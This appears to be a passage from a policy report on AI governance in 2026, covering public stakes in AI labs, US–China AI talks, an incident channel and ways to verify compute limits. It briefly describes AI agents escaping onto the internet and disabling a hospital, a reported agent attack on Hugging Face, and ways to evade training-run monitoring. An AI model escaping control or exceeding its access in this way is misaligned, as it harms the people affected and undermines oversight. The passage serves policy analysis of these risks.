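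The companies' change of mind has not changed the policy. Altman, who reportedly warned about China nine years earlier, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". By then officials had come to treat the race as a matter of national interest, and they continued to do so when some of its best-known advocates wanted to slow down.

### Public shares and nationalisation

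Several proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies, either instead of regulation or alongside it. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy that AI companies would pay in shares. Companies could do this without spending cash by issuing new shares, which would dilute existing owners. For example, a company with 100 shares could give a public fund about 5% by issuing it 5.3 new shares.

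At the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per American. If a fund paid out 4% of that every year, each person would get around $8. The total annual payout, $2.8 billion, is about what the White House requested for AI research in 2026. Such a stake would therefore matter more to public research than to household incomes, unless AI companies become far more valuable.

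Kalash thinks a small public stake could make AI companies more legitimate, but only if the government cannot use it to control them. An independent fund would hold the shares and have few or no votes and no say over what models may answer. Governments should also get something if a subsidised company fails, such as warrants (rights to buy its shares at a fixed price) or access to its safety documents. Otherwise taxpayers could end up rescuing private investors.

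A passive stake of this kind would not make development safer. It might encourage speed, because the public fund would gain if the company grew faster. Voting shares would let the government demand precautions, but a president could also use them to favour friends or shape the answers people get from models.

The government can also influence companies in which it has no stake. On 12 November Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a woman US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed its directors.

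Some people want the state to take over the leading laboratories completely. Altman himself has said that AGI might be better as a government project. Supporters argue that AGI would be too powerful for a few executives to control, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's founder. A single owner could also end the competition that makes each laboratory afraid to pause.

If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic and merged them, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners fairly. With OpenAI valued at $1.4 trillion and Anthropic at the $2 trillion or more it hopes to be worth, that would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. Many researchers might leave. Whoever controlled the merged laboratories would also have a dangerous amount of power. Voters could not remove that person until the next election, and that person might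 use the AI system to prevent the election from taking place.

Nationalisation would make AI safer only if the US government were more cautious than the companies, and in autumn 2026 it was less cautious than at least two of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work after the attacks, while the president called the danger a hoax. If the government had owned the two companies, their managers would have needed his approval to pause.

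## US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to bring their experts together to discuss the risks of AI. Their governments have held talks on the subject since then, with long gaps. In November 2026, President Trump discussed these risks with Xi in Shenzhen on the same day that he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI there. Since the 2023 agreement, both governments have published a principle about nuclear weapons and a plan to warn each other of AI incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

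After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account. If the same promise appears in both, either government can later hold the other to it. A promise that appears in only one may reflect that government's hopes or a misunderstanding.

| Meeting | Published by both governments | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They exchanged views on AI risks | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: protest at American restrictions |
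| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons; military AI calls for caution | Nothing important on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China: an agreement to hold government talks on AI, which US officials confirmed only in interviews |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | US: an agreement to say "super intelligence" |
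| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new commitment on AI | US: an understanding on military decisions. China: a general call for human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials brought different complaints to their meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. According to the Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China protested against American restrictions and supported the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out.

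Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That is only partly right, since the American account also lists China's science and industry ministries. But the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington.

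Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) use almost identical wording. Jake Sullivan said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the two countries' first such statement. Both governments also published a call for caution in military AI. China's version is in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

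The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response to a leader who has minutes to choose. Neither government explained how the other could check its nuclear command systems. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to find red lines that both can accept.

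Official talks then stopped. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped to run it both ended with the change of president in 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds the gap of more than two years remarkable, given that AI was advancing fast and incidents were becoming more common.

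### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing in May covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but not AI. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices and on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on while the countries were competing.

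In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at the first AI talks of Trump's term, planned for September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected officials to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

The US and China reached their clearest agreement so far at the Washington summit in September. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

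The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint reports that China's foreign ministry wrote only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference could matter if the two governments later promised to limit "super intelligence", because the promise might apply to every chatbot or only to systems far more capable than people.

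Trump set narrow bounds for the dialogue. He told reporters that a country in the lead does not share its technology and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026).

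No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account says the two countries should keep AI under human control but does not mention military limits. Bessent's version goes much further than Lima because it covers conventional weapons and perhaps cyberattacks.

It is also unclear what the understanding would require. The governments have not defined a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nor is it clear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. If approving the operation were enough, thousands of drones could choose their own targets after one person pressed a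 button. Until Beijing publishes the same promise, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as one side's description of a conversation.

As of early December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation, trade and Taiwan are among the expected subjects (*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, 2026). The leaders will have few distractions, since Washington had already cut the summit's wider agenda by July (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

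### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have agreed that the channel should exist. They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident, named the offices at each end or set a deadline for warning the other side. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times still described the plan as an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism.

A government can only warn its rival about incidents it knows of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal requirement, although Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering one. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November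 2025, but that rule mainly covers the organisation under attack, which may know nothing about the AI system responsible.

The governments would also have to agree on when to send a warning. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also many more of them, and each would reveal something about an American or Chinese company's failures. A government that found this embarrassing might stop reporting.

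The channel would need technical staff who can read computer logs and reach the companies at night. Washington could use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models. Staff at both ends would need regular practice, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before a crisis.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which US and Chinese naval officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They think such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The two navies met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

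The maritime talks have also failed when relations were tense. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. An AI channel would be more reliable if junior technical staff could use it without political approval.

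Turning a summit promise into a working arrangement can also take months. In September the leaders agreed on a memorandum on military crisis communications. In November the two militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

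### If an AI agent shut down a hospital

Chan's example of an incident worth reporting is an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose that an American company is testing an agent, which escapes onto the internet and disables the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. A working channel would involve roughly these steps:

1. The hospital reports the failure to Chinese officials, who cannot yet tell an accident from a crime or an American attack.
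2. The American company notices that its agent is responsible, stops it and saves the logs.
3. The company tells the US government.
4. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough for a warning.
5. Their technical staff tell China when the attack began, which network addresses the agent used, whether it is still running and how to block it. They don't have to reveal how the model works.
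6. Chinese staff compare this information with the hospital's records and check that the attack has stopped.
7. If the attack continues or spreads to critical systems, the staff alert more senior officials and, if necessary, the two leaders.

The second step could take the longest. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. In that time, hospital patients could die and Beijing could retaliate.

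China could speed this up by sending the suspicious network addresses to Washington through the channel and asking about them. American officials could then have every large AI company check its logs the same day. The victim will often notice an attack before the developer does, so the governments should design the channel for enquiries as well as admissions.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary technical channel limited to shared dangers such as accidents, theft and misuse by criminals. The governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. That makes sense once the cause is known, but in the first hours of an incident, responders in Chengdu, for example, would not know which kind it was. Uncertain cases therefore need to start in the technical channel.

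A warning also has to be believable. In an invented example, Beijing first thinks that an accident and a deliberate American attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to report 80% of accidents quickly and to falsely report 5% of attacks as accidents. A warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 94%, while the absence of one would lower it to 17%.

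Beijing may overestimate how much Washington knows about accidents at American AI companies. If the companies miss or hide most accidents, Washington will usually stay silent because it has not heard about them, and Beijing will mistake the silence for a sign of an attack. An incident channel could therefore make some crises worse if companies are not required to report accidents.

### What China proposes

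China wants rules that go beyond a channel for discussing accidents. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gave the United Nations the central role. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The Chinese plan covers safety tests, common standards, sharing information about threats, and help for developing countries that lack computing power and expertise.

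Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI rules between countries and share the technology. Neither the plan nor the organisation would limit how capable models may become, so even full American support for them would not slow the race to AGI.

These proposals suit China's interests. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and many want cheap models and resent American control of chips. A rule that AI technology should be widely shared would also weaken the case for export controls. The proposals are partly propaganda, but they also address a real problem, because poorer countries have little say in rules that a few governments and companies write. Washington prefers cooperation that is less binding.

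Some Chinese experts' suggestions would fit the bilateral talks better. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. Shared levels would make the disagreement over thresholds easier to settle. For example, a harmless intrusion could go into a monthly report, the hospital's case would require a call the same day, and a threat to nuclear command systems would go straight to the leaders.

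A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She recommends technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises for an AI emergency, and common terminology. Bessent has said he wants to exchange testing methods too, so the two governments could probably make progress soonest on testing.

### How could either side verify a limit?

A promise to limit AGI development would need much stronger checks than an incident channel does, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal. Inspectors can measure the computing power used to train a model but not how close it is to AGI, so a treaty would probably limit the size of training runs or the number of chips in one place.

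| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Registered chips that have disappeared | Chips that nobody registered | Makers keep serial numbers, but the two countries share no registry |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips, their connections and the operator's logs | Secret sites and falsified logs | Neither country inspects the other's |
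| Satellite and power monitoring | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | What the chips are calculating, and small sites | Both countries have the satellites |
| Network monitoring | Heavy traffic between chips that are training one model | Training methods that need little traffic | Operators monitor their own networks |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location and, in future, the size of its training runs | Old chips, or chips whose owner has tampered with them | Optional location software from Nvidia; the rest is mostly research |

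Inspectors could check a registry by sampling chips at random. If 1% of the registered chips are missing and inspectors choose 300, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding that at least one is missing. That chance is about the same whether the registry lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But sampling the registry would not detect smuggled chips or those from a secret production line, so inspectors would have to monitor chip factories as well.

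Even 1% of China's computing power can matter if it is unaccounted for. China has the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, so 1% would be 27,000. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, these could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the estimate for training GPT-4. That is less than a fifth of the computation used in the largest known training runs of 2025, so a treaty that allowed runs as large as those could tolerate the loss.

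Power monitoring works best when a training run uses a single giant site. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's Blackwell chips would draw about 117 megawatts for 100 days. Split across ten sites, it would draw about 12 megawatts at each, which is normal for a commercial data centre. Whether such a split is practical depends on long-distance training like that in Liu Yunjie's tests.

Network monitors could help to find a divided training run, because chips training one model together constantly exchange updates, while chips answering customers' questions mostly work in small, separate groups. A treaty could also limit the speed of the connections between groups, so that a data centre could serve customers but would train models very slowly. Developers could partly evade this limit by exchanging updates less often.

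On-chip checks could be used in places inspectors can't visit. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between server and chip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Future chips could also keep a tamper-resistant record of their computations, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account of a training run.

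Beijing is unlikely to trust such a mechanism if an American company controls it. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Washington would be just as suspicious of a record from a Huawei chip. Experts from both countries would have to examine the designs together, and each government would worry that the other was learning how to sabotage its chips.

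If AI agents can do research on their successors, even perfect monitoring of training runs would not cover that work. A company needs many chips to run those agents, but to a network monitor they may look like agents doing paid work for customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to records of what the agents were doing, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

Verification can therefore make a large violation risky but cannot yet rule out a small one. If a government expects cheating to gain the other side only a few months, the existing satellites and a shared registry might be enough. If it expects a small secret project to produce a decisive advantage, it will want near certainty, which none of these methods provides.

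### What the nuclear precedent supports

The United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons while competing fiercely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the AI race to their nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. To escape the same danger, he wants a new détente, or easing of tensions, between the United States and China, based on AI arms control. He also thinks that less competition between the two countries would make the leading American companies compete less ruthlessly.

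One encouraging part of the Cold War record is that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The two superpowers set up a hotline in 1963 and backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In the 1970s they joined other exporters in restricting nuclear supplies. When a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a South African nuclear test in 1977, Moscow told Washington, and together they pressed South Africa to stop. It did, although it later built six bombs in secret before giving them up.

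But these agreements did little to slow the race between the superpowers. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986. The treaty let both countries keep their weapons and restricted mainly everyone else, which is much easier for two rivals to accept than a limit on themselves.

Fear also helped bring the US and the Soviet Union together. They agreed to set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led to nuclear war. AI has not yet caused a comparable crisis, and waiting for one would be a dangerous way to reach an agreement.

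AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium by weighing what is left, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A treaty can also allow nuclear power while forbidding bombs, because most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched far too little for a bomb. The same AI chips, however, can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit on computing power will, after three years, allow a model that would need 27 times the limit today. An AI treaty would therefore need limits that officials can tighten quickly, and each revision would reopen the argument about who benefits.

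Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after an attack, neither could gain much by cheating on a nuclear arms treaty, because a few hundred extra warheads changed little. But some American and Chinese officials may believe that cheating on an AGI treaty would bring a lasting advantage.

So the precedent supports keeping dangerous AI from third parties more than it supports a joint halt to AGI. Bessent named that aim in May 2026 when he spoke of non-state actors. The two governments could agree not to let their companies publish the weights of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because any release would be public and each country could test the other's open-weight models.

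China would give up more, since its companies rely more on open releases to win foreign users. Washington might have to offer something in return, such as chips for running models or access to American safety tests. Both governments already have some power to enforce such a deal, as China's registration of open releases and America's suspension of Fable show. Each country could check that the other was complying, though the deal would not stop theft or slow the laboratories' own work.
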